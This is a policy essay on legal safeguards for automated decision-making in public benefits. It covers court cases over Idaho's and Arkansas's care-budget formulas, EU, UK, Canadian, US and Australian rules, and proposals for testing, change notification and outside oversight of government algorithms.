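The department also proposed a new letter with a copy of the person's calculation attached, but the trial judge rejected it. People cannot tell from this year's numbers alone why they are getting less than last year, or whether their own scores changed or the state changed the weights. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the original letters were inadequate, because a notice must give reasons in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. It upheld an order that kept budgets at their earlier levels for everyone in the program.

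When the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the records behind the tool, they found many problems besides the letters. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the department began with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Others had missing data or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The department knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little.

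The department's own staff estimated that the budget would be inadequate for 10% to 15% of participants. The department replied that the average person spent less than their budget allowed. The judge answered that this could be true while hundreds of people still lacked the care they needed. When the department had offered human review, it raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for review, so the tool's overall error rate may have been much lower, but the high rate of increases was a poor reason to abolish the process.

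The remaining appeals gave people little chance of success. One of two program managers reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the statute nor the department defined. A person who lost at this stage received no reasons for the decision. At the later hearing, the officer could uphold the decision or send it back but could not change the budget.

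The person also could not challenge the assessment properly. Assessors added up scores by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people see the questions and answers but kept the booklet out of hearings because its publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. The department expected service coordinators and others to help them but did not pay those helpers specifically for the work, even though a hearing alone usually took two to four hours.

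The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which under American law includes benefits they are entitled to. He ordered the department to produce plans to improve and test the tool, define "health and safety", let people use the booklet in appeals, and, before confirming a participant's cut, get a competent person to commit to helping them. He did not object to budget limits as such, and he rejected the claim that they were discriminatory on their face.

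### What changed in Idaho, and what did not

The order that froze the cuts restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the recipients. The parties then settled on terms that, according to Courthouse News, included a clearer notice, written health and safety criteria, free training on appeals, and a new budget tool to be designed with help from an outside consultant and the recipients. The public also gained the right to inspect the state's budget formulas.

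The new tool was supposed to take about two years. The state chose one built on an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, but its publisher would not let recipients see the user's manual. A judge held that withholding the manual from people throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic" (quoted by the ACLU of Idaho). The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to start again.

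In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The judge thought it was a close decision because the department had made serious efforts and federal officials had complicated the launch by asking it to run the old and new assessments side by side. But the department had decided on its own to delay instead of asking the court for more time. It was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

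The right to proper notice therefore preserved funding for thousands of people for more than a decade. This was a large success, but it did not give Idaho a sound formula. The state might have saved several years if, before signing a contract, it had required any publisher or vendor to agree that people could see and use whatever determined their budgets.

### Citron's technological due process

Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor, first described these problems in full in *Technological Due Process* (2008), three years before Idaho changed its formula. One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Among other errors, the system denied Medicaid to pregnant women who qualified for it.

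Her central argument is that American law protects people in separate ways when agencies make rules (public consultation) and when they decide cases (hearings), and that neither protection adequately covers automation. A programmer who mistranslates a policy into code has in effect made a new rule without consultation. The hearing then concerns one person's facts, and the officer may assume that the computer applied the policy correctly.

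For individual cases, Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so that the agency could write a real explanation. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's output. For the rules, she proposed that agencies publish their source code, test systems against sample cases before launch and regularly afterwards, and give the public a say in how the systems are built. Agencies would also avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

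She also warned that courts applying the *Mathews* test might weigh the cost of having an expert examine software against only one person's benefit, which would make the examination look far too expensive. Courts should count the benefit to everyone in the program, since a fault the expert finds may affect them all. The Arkansas trial supports this argument. Her individual remedies would have helped less there, since an audit trail would have accurately recorded the wrong rule that the miscoded system applied, but somebody would still have had to compare it with the right one.

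### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on the third, so a benefit claimant's protection depends heavily on the national statute.

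Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agency that scores benefit claims for fraud may fall under Article 22 even when a different office stops the payments, if that office draws strongly on the score. Someone still has to prove that the office does so, and the evidence will usually be inside the agency.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's highest court explained what this means in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her finances too weak. The credit firm cited trade secrets and would not fully explain the assessment.

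The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The firm might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

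By this standard, Idaho would have had to tell K.C. something like "your budget would be $8,000 higher if we still counted your need for help with mobility" (the figure is invented). A list of weights would not have been enough. But even that personal explanation would not have revealed that the department had built the tool from a fifth of its records. The recipients' lawyers needed the formula and the data to discover that. A person deciding whether to appeal needs different information from an expert testing the system, and an agency should be ready to supply both. The EU AI Act also contains a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

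In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law. It would probably have a limited effect on public agencies, because it would keep the exception they mostly use.

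### The UK swaps a restriction for safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, changed the rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it has a lawful ground for using the data. It must also give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

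A stricter rule still applies to special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or biometrics. Decisions based on such data need explicit consent or, subject to further conditions, a contractual or legal justification. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers make regulations about what that phrase covers.

The government argued that the old rule was hard to apply and discouraged useful automation, and that safeguards protect people better than a restriction with unclear exceptions. This argument has some merit, because the old restriction never stopped an agency from automating where a statute allowed it, and the four safeguards are the part of the law that a claimant can use.

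Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, opposed the change while it was before Parliament. It argued that ordinary data can still produce discriminatory results, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or poverty. It also objected to giving a minister the power to redefine meaningful involvement. It cited a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions uses in claims for a sickness and disability benefit. An official reviews each case, but the department acknowledges in its risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion. If this review counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant gets none of the safeguards.

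The group overstated the problem when it warned that people would have no recourse, because the Act requires a way to contest the decision. Its point about human involvement is stronger. Green makes the same objection to rules such as Article 22, arguing that they give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer.

The UK safeguards can also come too late. An agency can comply by explaining a decision after making it, and the Act does not require it to keep paying a benefit while someone objects. Medicaid's ten days' warning and continued care better protect a person who depends on benefits, provided the software applies them correctly.

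### People whom individual rights do not reach

Some people never find out there is anything to contest. If a risk score sends Doyle's claim to the slow queue, Doyle gets no letter about it and sees only a delay. Others receive a notice but have no reason to suspect the software. Arkansas recipients with cerebral palsy could read that their hours had fallen, but had no hint that the program had processed their diagnosis incorrectly.

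Others know about the decision but lack the means to contest it effectively. Before the federal ruling, Arkansas recipients had won only nine of 196 appeals, according to their lawyer, and most of the winners had legal aid lawyers who argued procedural points. In Idaho, the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for part of four years' work. Few individuals could have paid those fees, and the case depended on a civil liberties organisation and on a law that makes the government pay the plaintiffs' legal fees when it loses.

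Winning an individual appeal can remove the person best placed to challenge the system from the lawsuit against it. Ledgerwood won his administrative appeal in June 2016 and got his hours back. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas then dismissed him from the federal suit because he no longer had a loss to complain of. Jacobs's son kept the case going by dropping his mother's appeal, so to contest the notices she had to give up one way to get her own hours back. The judge protected her benefits in the meantime but declined to stop the state from using the tool on others.

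Federal courts may also refuse to hear claims against a state over past violations. Gillian Filyaw argued that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage in Nebraska in 2024 violated due process. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports that in August 2025 the Eighth Circuit held that the state's immunity barred her claim because she had not alleged an ongoing violation. The Arkansas recipients had overcome the same objection because the state would reassess them every year by the same method. In a petition to the Supreme Court, *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), she asked whether a continuing loss of property without due process counts as an ongoing violation. If it does not, people who lose benefits once because of a faulty system may find it harder to get into federal court than people whose benefits are at risk every year.

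Class actions address part of this problem. The Idaho order, for example, protected everyone in the program. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules", so that a successful challenge would normally also help others affected by the same fault. After Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, before a colleague argued for compensating them. The colleague was right, because nobody could have appealed against a fault that the department had not noticed. Software at least makes such people easy to find, because the agency can run the corrected formula over its stored assessments and list everyone whose hours change.

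## What should an agency have to show before it uses or changes a system?

Before it launches a system, and again whenever the system or the law changes, an agency should have to show that the law lets it automate the decision, that the system gets realistic cases right often enough for its purpose, and that a named official can switch it off. Appeals cannot replace these checks. Arkansas recipients with cerebral palsy had no way of knowing that the software had miscoded their diagnosis, but an agency that had worked through a few such cases by hand before launch would probably have noticed the error.

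### What to prove, and when

An agency should first show that it has legal authority for the system, because a system can accurately apply an unlawful rule, as Robodebt's income averaging showed. According to Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal bills, the parliamentary committees that scrutinise legislation generally expect a statute to identify which decisions software may make. The Office also advises agencies to consider not automating some functions, such as the review of other decisions.

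Whether a system works depends on what the agency wants it to do. A fraud model trained on past investigations may predict who investigators used to suspect instead of who committed fraud. The agency therefore needs test cases with known answers, separate results for different groups, and a comparison with the staff the system would assist or replace. Separately, to test whether the system follows the law, lawyers write down the correct result for a range of cases, including awkward ones, before anyone runs them through the software.

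In an impact assessment, the agency works out how the remaining errors would affect people. A false fraud alert may make one claimant wait a week and cause another to lose their home. Caseworkers and claimants often know of circumstances that designers miss, such as fuel repayments that look like income, so the agency should consult them while it can still change the design.

The official responsible for the system needs the authority to stop it at once and enough staff to decide cases by hand while it is off. Australia's employment department took about four months to stop its unlawful cancellations after receiving draft legal advice.

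Much of this work should happen before the agency buys anything. *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, describes an argument by Berkeley professors Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger that agencies tend to treat software as an ordinary purchase and concentrate on price and fair bidding, even when the vendor has already made policy choices in the design. In the *Loomis* case, for example, Wisconsin conceded that it was unclear how the risk-scoring program accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to justify these policy choices whenever a design limits the agency's future discretion and has legal consequences.

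### Canada: four levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and binds most federal departments. Before launch, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers matters such as the data, the type of decision and how easily the department could reverse it. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
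|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At level II and above, the department also needs a review by qualified experts. It must publish its assessment and update it when the system's function or scope changes.

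The department scores itself, and strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%. For example, a system with a raw score of 55% is at level III, which starts just above 50%. The reduction moves it to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. A department can therefore replace a human decision-maker with other safeguards. Given the poor record of human reviewers, that may sometimes be a good choice, but the department makes it on its own.

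In 2024, a register compiled by university researchers listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, but departments had published only about 20 assessments. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other cases, because the directive exempts national security systems and did not originally cover systems from before April 2020, and many tools play no part in decisions about people. But when a tool has no published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether it did not need one or the department failed to do it. The directive is an internal policy, not a statute, so the Treasury Board is mainly responsible for enforcing it.

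### The United States: safeguards that agencies can waive

OMB memorandum M-25-21, which defines high-impact AI, also tells agencies to adopt AI faster. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system in realistic conditions before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. The agency also has to monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and appeals, and seek feedback from users and the public. It must stop using a system that does not comply.

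The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards by finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers but doesn't need outside approval to grant them. Limited pilots and national security systems are exempt from the safeguards.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. The gaps Brookings found come from the 2025 inventory, so they show how much agencies still had to do shortly before the deadline, not how many missed it. Reclassification may be a bigger weakness than waivers, because the safeguards no longer apply once an agency decides its AI is not the principal basis for a decision, and the agency then doesn't need a waiver.

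### The European Union: duties that have not started

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and some uses in policing, migration and the courts. The developer must test and document a system intended for such a use. A public body that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, register its use in an EU database and tell people that it is used in decisions about them.

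Before first use, the public body must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. It has to describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them and how the body will respond if it does. It sends the results to a regulator and puts a summary in the database, although entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. The regulator does not normally approve a system in advance but can later order the public body to correct or withdraw it.

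Under the Act, a developer must repeat the formal compliance check after a "substantial modification" to a system. Changes to a learning system do not count if the developer planned and documented them in the original check. This rule is useful because it gives developers a reason to decide early how much they will let a system change as it learns.

The Act's exemptions are wide. Its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can also fall outside the high-risk class, unless they profile individuals.

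These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public bodies have until August 2030, unless someone significantly changes the design. An agency can therefore put off the duties for years by leaving an old system alone, which discourages it from fixing the systems that may need repair most.

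### Australia in 2026

Australia has no general law on automated decision-making in government. Parliament has authorised it one statute at a time, and there were 46 such provisions by 2024. Many of them contain no safeguards, according to a Human Technology Institute submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) now tells agencies to expect transparency requirements and safeguards in any new provision.

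Voluntary disclosure has failed. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 federal agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four explicitly said so on their websites. A duty to disclose significant automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on how the duty should work in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026).

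In July, six ministers announced that the attorney-general would develop a framework to regulate federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The attorney-general's department had already held a consultation on such a framework, starting in late 2024. The ministers promised that the framework would support fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but did not settle what agencies would have to do.

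Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more specific proposal, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September. It would require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant administrative action, notify the people affected and explain decisions to them. High-risk systems would need a human override. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, an entry on the parliament-tracking site OPAX, adds that the Ombudsman would be able to review and audit systems and that there would be a public register. The bill would not itself authorise any automation, and it would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

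Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the people she surveyed want mandatory rules, but she consulted residents of only one electorate, who may not be typical of the country. The bill's last recorded stage is its second reading in the House of Representatives, on the day she introduced it. It is unlikely to pass without government support.

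By then Parliament had already passed a law that took the opposite approach. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 774,000 people with disabilities. Among many other changes, a bill the government introduced in May would let software make "evaluative determinations" for the scheme. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains that the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that something is true. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed this.

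Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions took effect a week later, on the timetable in the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) and in People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*.

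Amendments to the bill added some protection. The head of the agency that runs the scheme must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). That leaves enough time to read about a system, but too little to test it. An independent review in 2029 must examine the effect on appeal rights but is not required to cover automation.

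The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further Senate amendments on automation, but it describes new rules on debts. The agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, allow them 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover it. These steps would have helped Robodebt's victims, although they would still have had to notice the income averaging.

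| | Who is covered | What triggers the duties | What the agency must publish | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Most federal departments | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision, or a change in its function or scope | Its impact assessment | A senior official at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV |
| United States | Federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | An inventory entry and a summary of waivers | The agency's own officials |
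| European Union, from December 2027 | Developers and users of listed high-risk systems | First use, or a substantial modification | A database entry, sometimes in a closed section | Regulators, usually after launch |
| Australia, disability scheme | The agency that runs the scheme | The start of certain automated arrangements | Details, at least seven days ahead | Parliament when it granted the power, with no outside approval of each system |

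Canada comes closest to requiring outside approval, and only for systems at its highest level.

### May an agency automate discretion?

The Australian government gives modest examples of the new power, such as administrative tasks like processing claims and payments, and says its aim is faster and better service. There is a good practical argument for including evaluative decisions, because statutes often make a routine step depend on an official's state of mind, such as being "satisfied" of something. If the law banned software from every such step, people could wait weeks for staff to approve payments that nobody disputes. Human discretion is also inconsistent, as Coglianese and Lai point out.

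In their submission, Brennan and colleagues accept that automation can help the scheme. They give the example of a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. Software can check the list as well as a person can, because the check requires no judgment. Deciding what support a disabled person needs does require judgment, and the people affected may need human help to make their circumstances understood. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend that software generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person. They also object to letting the minister add to the list of automated provisions without a new statute, and to the limits on review in the bill as introduced.

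New Zealand has set a similar limit. A welfare bill that passed its final reading in May allows wider automation, but only for straightforward decisions that require no discretion, according to the government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026).

The exception for beneficial decisions seems the best answer, because it would let software approve clear cases quickly and leave refusals to staff. But the law needs to define "beneficial" carefully, because a decision can be partly an approval and partly a refusal, as when someone asks for 35 hours of support and the software awards 20. The law should treat any award below the request as a refusal. Otherwise, an agency could automate cuts by classifying them as approvals.

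The government's examples do not limit its power to automate decisions. If it wants to automate only claims and payments, the statute could have named those decisions, as the scrutiny committees generally expect.

### Green's proposal: evidence first, then approval

Australia's Parliament had no evidence about any particular system when it approved a power to automate. Green proposes that agencies first produce evidence about a specific tool and then seek approval for it.

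In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. It has to show that the algorithm respects fundamental rights, suits the kind of decision and is trustworthy. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it needs evidence that they can do so and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Without that evidence, the agency cannot use the algorithm for those decisions. In the second stage, it publishes the justification and waits for democratic review and approval.

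The first stage would have required Idaho's department to justify using so few records for its budget tool, and to account for its own staff's estimate that some budgets would be too low, before it made the cuts. Instead, recipients learned of these problems through years of litigation.

Democratic approval gives weaker protection to small or unpopular groups, because a majority that wants to spend less may welcome a harsh system, however well the agency describes it. When a court barred the Arkansas care formula, state legislators approved an emergency rule on it the same week. The first stage must therefore be able to block a system by itself, which probably means letting a court or independent body reject a weak justification.

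Green's requirements would also be hard for a small agency to meet, because it may not be able to run its own experiments on human oversight. It could rely on another agency's results if the tool, staff and cases were similar enough.

### Caputo's dossier and change trigger

Approval at launch says little about a system that the agency later retrains. Caputo addresses this with a Model and System Dossier, a file that an American agency would have to create for any AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The file would record:

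- what the system does, and whether staff really use any discretion they have over its output
- where its data came from and what is missing from them
- how well it performs, including for different groups, and how it fails under deliberate attack
- how the agency will monitor it and what explanations it can produce
- every change, with the reasons
- who is responsible, and what the vendor refuses to disclose.

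The dossier would become part of the official record that courts review, so a claimant could challenge a decision by pointing to a missing test or a known fault the agency ignored. A dossier for a high-stakes system would need much more detail than one for a program that sorts mail.

After a material change, an agency would have to log the change, update the dossier, give notice and explain what it expected to happen. These requirements are lighter than a full public consultation and would grow with the importance of the change. Caputo suggests judging whether a change is material by its effect on outcomes, on the reasoning behind them, on particular groups and on the basic structure of the model.

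Suppose that the agency handling Doyle's housing allowance retrains its fraud model. It receives 50,000 claims a year, including 10,000 from people with irregular hours. It has decided in advance that a shift of more than one percentage point in the share of claims held for investigation is material. Before launch, it runs both versions on last year's claims, for which it has since established which were fraudulent:

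| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular-hours claims held | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,700 of 10,000 (17%) |
| Other claims held | 3,000 of 40,000 (7.5%) | 2,400 of 40,000 (6%) |
| All claims held | 4,000 of 50,000 (8%) | 4,100 of 50,000 (8.2%) |
| Held claims that were fraudulent | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 902 of 4,100 (22%) |

The overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, which is below the threshold, and the structure is unchanged because both versions use logistic regression. But the rate for people with irregular hours rises by seven points. The weights also show that the new version relies mainly on how much a person's pay varies, while the old one relied on the gap between declared and recorded income. The update is therefore material because it affects one group and changes the reasoning, even though it finds more fraud.

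The agency would have to announce that it expects to hold about 700 more claims a year from people with irregular hours and about 600 fewer from everyone else. Doyle could then attach payslips to the next claim, and a tenants' group could argue that variable pay is not a sign of dishonesty. If the same claims got the same scores after a later security patch, the agency would only have to log the patch.

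The trigger would miss a series of small changes. An agency could make five updates that each raised the overall rate by 0.8 points, for a total of four points, without crossing the threshold. It should therefore compare each new version with the last one it announced, not with the one it is replacing. The trigger would also have missed the Australian job seekers' case, where only the law changed, so it should cover legal amendments too.

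There is also a legal difficulty, because in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the US Supreme Court barred judges from adding consultation requirements that Congress had not imposed. Caputo replies that changing a model in a way that alters the standard applied to people amends the rule in substance, so the existing requirements already apply. Courts might accept this for a change like the one in the example, but an agency could argue that the model only chooses which claims to check, so a statute would be a safer basis for requiring consultation.

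### Does this become paperwork?

Extra procedure can do harm. A benefits office with a long backlog may leave people without money while it documents a system that could have paid them sooner. Caputo takes this objection seriously and cites a recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction to the rule.

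The time needed to test a system is easier to justify when the system affects many decisions. If the agency in the example spent 1,000 hours testing its fraud model, that would be 1.2 minutes for each of the 50,000 claims it handles in a year. For an office with 200 claims a year, the same testing would take five hours per claim, and the office might do better to keep deciding claims by hand. An agency's duties should therefore depend on how many people a system affects as well as how much it could harm each of them. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, the policy paper behind her bill, Chaney (2026) likewise promises minimal compliance requirements based on risk.

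The more serious worry is that an agency can complete all the paperwork and learn nothing. The impact assessments that Mulligan and Bamberger favour would make an agency explain its choices but would not dictate the result. An assessment is much more useful if the agency has to report the result of a test it could fail, such as whether its error rate is within a limit set beforehand. Caputo would add an incentive by having courts defer more to agencies whose systems had passed a proper audit.

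An agency could also skip some procedural steps. It could reuse one set of tests across many decisions, and the EU's allowance for changes planned in advance would let it make routine updates without repeating the whole process. Even for simple systems, it should still have to show its legal authority and test the system against the law. This costs little compared with repaying hundreds of thousands of people, as the Australian government had to do after Robodebt.

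### When a later government inherits the controls

Compliance procedures can also help a government that wants to abuse the system. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that because language models produce uncertain outputs, an agency needs stable review criteria before it can use them in legal decisions. Those criteria help overseers detect departures from the law, but they also let officials learn the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface".

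A new leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents would normally have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively. Some might refuse or talk to the press. With an automated review process, a few insiders could revise a case until it passed, then use the same method many more times, with a plausible justification on file each time.

In Peterson's formal model, one government chooses the safeguards, agencies automate under pressure to save money, and a successor who may be hostile to democracy inherits the result. Once the safeguards deter open violations, making the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger, because insiders can learn how it works more easily. Later democratic governments may also struggle to undo the automation.

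The model shows that this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The 2017 change to ICE's detention tool is a partial example, since a new administration altered inherited software to suit its policy. But it did so fairly openly, and Hausman later used the tool's records to measure the effect. Without records, an abusive government would have had less to learn from, but outsiders would have had much less evidence to use against it. That is a good reason to keep the documentation for benefits and similar decisions.

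Peterson does not recommend abandoning it either, and argues for keeping decisions visible to overseers while making the boundary harder for insiders to learn. An agency could do this by logging failed attempts as well as the version that finally passed, and giving an auditor outside the executive access to the log. The auditor could then see if someone had submitted the same case 30 times with small changes.

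Narrow legal powers also help, because a government then has to ask the legislature before it automates more kinds of decisions. Australia's 2026 Act already covers evaluative decisions, so a future government could automate far more of the disability scheme than claims and payments without asking Parliament for a new power.

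## Who checks the system once it is running?

Auditors, ombudsmen, regulators, courts and legislatures can check a running system from outside the team that operates it. But the bodies that can order an agency to stop usually learn of a fault late, and those that could find it early can often only recommend changes. Robodebt ran for four years even though lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman had each examined part of it.

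### What each body can see and compel

Powers differ between countries, but the general pattern is as follows:

| Body | What it can see | What it can make an agency do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Whatever agencies enter | Nothing by itself | The Dutch register took more than three years to reach 1,000 entries |
| Internal auditor | Files, staff and software inside the agency | Nothing directly, because it advises managers | It can check all year round |
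| National audit office | Files across many agencies | Hand over information | In the UK, a year from the auditors' report on AI to the parliamentary committee's |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and the agency's files | Usually hand over information, but not change a decision | Three months for Robodebt, about six for the aged care algorithm |
| Data protection authority in the EU | Personal data and how the agency uses them | Correct or stop that use | It must update a complainant within three months, with no general deadline for a decision |
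| Court | Evidence that the parties obtain | Pay, change a system or stop using it | In Idaho, about four years from the lawsuit to the ruling on the budget tool |
| Legislature | Auditors' reports and answers to its questions | Obey a new law | In the UK, some changes are due 21 months after the committee's report |

A national audit office can examine problems that no claimant would think to complain about. *Een schat aan gegevens* (2026), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), concluded that the state's data registers are not resilient enough against disruption and misuse. Many public services rely on these records of citizens and businesses. A person who gets a wrong decision would probably blame the agency that sent it, even if the fault lay in a register that several agencies share.

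Audit offices rely on legislators to follow up, which can take years. Britain's National Audit Office reported on AI in government in March 2024. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* (2025) followed a year later and questioned whether the technology department had enough leverage over other departments. UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024), the inquiry's official page, lists government responses in July and September 2025 and a further letter that November. In May 2026 the department moved several deadlines again, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), including the deadline for guidance on reporting AI performance in annual reports, which moved from June to December 2026. The department still says it will carry out every recommendation.

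An ombudsman can investigate a whole system as well as a single complaint, but an agency can decline to follow its advice, as Australia's health department did when it only noted the recommendation on overrides. EU data protection authorities have much stronger powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can demand access to an agency's data and equipment and ban it from processing the data, although each country decides whether they can fine public bodies. But because their remit is data protection, they may have few grounds to challenge a formula that uses accurate data lawfully and still gives people too little care.

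A court can order almost any remedy, but only after someone sues. It then has to decide what to do about all the other cases. Caputo points out that cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could leave millions of people waiting for new ones, including many whom the fault never affected. A court can instead send the decisions back to the agency but leave them in force while the agency fixes the problem. If the system has systematically refused benefits to eligible people, Caputo accepts that the court may have to cancel the decisions.

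### What registers disclose

Outsiders can't ask about a system they have never heard of. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to test whether a member of the public could find out which ones did. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that four agencies said they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decision-making.

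The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, since the staff did not question them and an agency with authority to automate may never have used it. Outside evidence suggested that two of the 19 were automating decisions, but the commissioner could not tell whether the other 17 were. Chaney's statement that 23 agencies were using automation therefore goes beyond the evidence. Still, it is worrying that a regulator could learn so little by the means open to the public.

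IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an agency that claimed in its AI statement not to use AI without human oversight, although software calculated the fees on its online portal. The claim could be accurate, because a fee calculator need not count as AI, but it would mislead readers. The commissioner therefore recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automation, down to simple calculators, and list the decisions that involve it.

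Requiring agencies to publish information does not make it useful. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but researchers found many hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Australia's Department of Education asked the commissioner to make sure any extra administrative burden was appropriate and well targeted. That request is reasonable, though agencies need a list of their automated decisions for their own purposes anyway.

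In Britain, public bodies fill in a template under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, explaining how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. The government launched the standard in 2021 but had published only 33 records by January 2025. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the register held 125 records by spring 2026, and departments had met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify.

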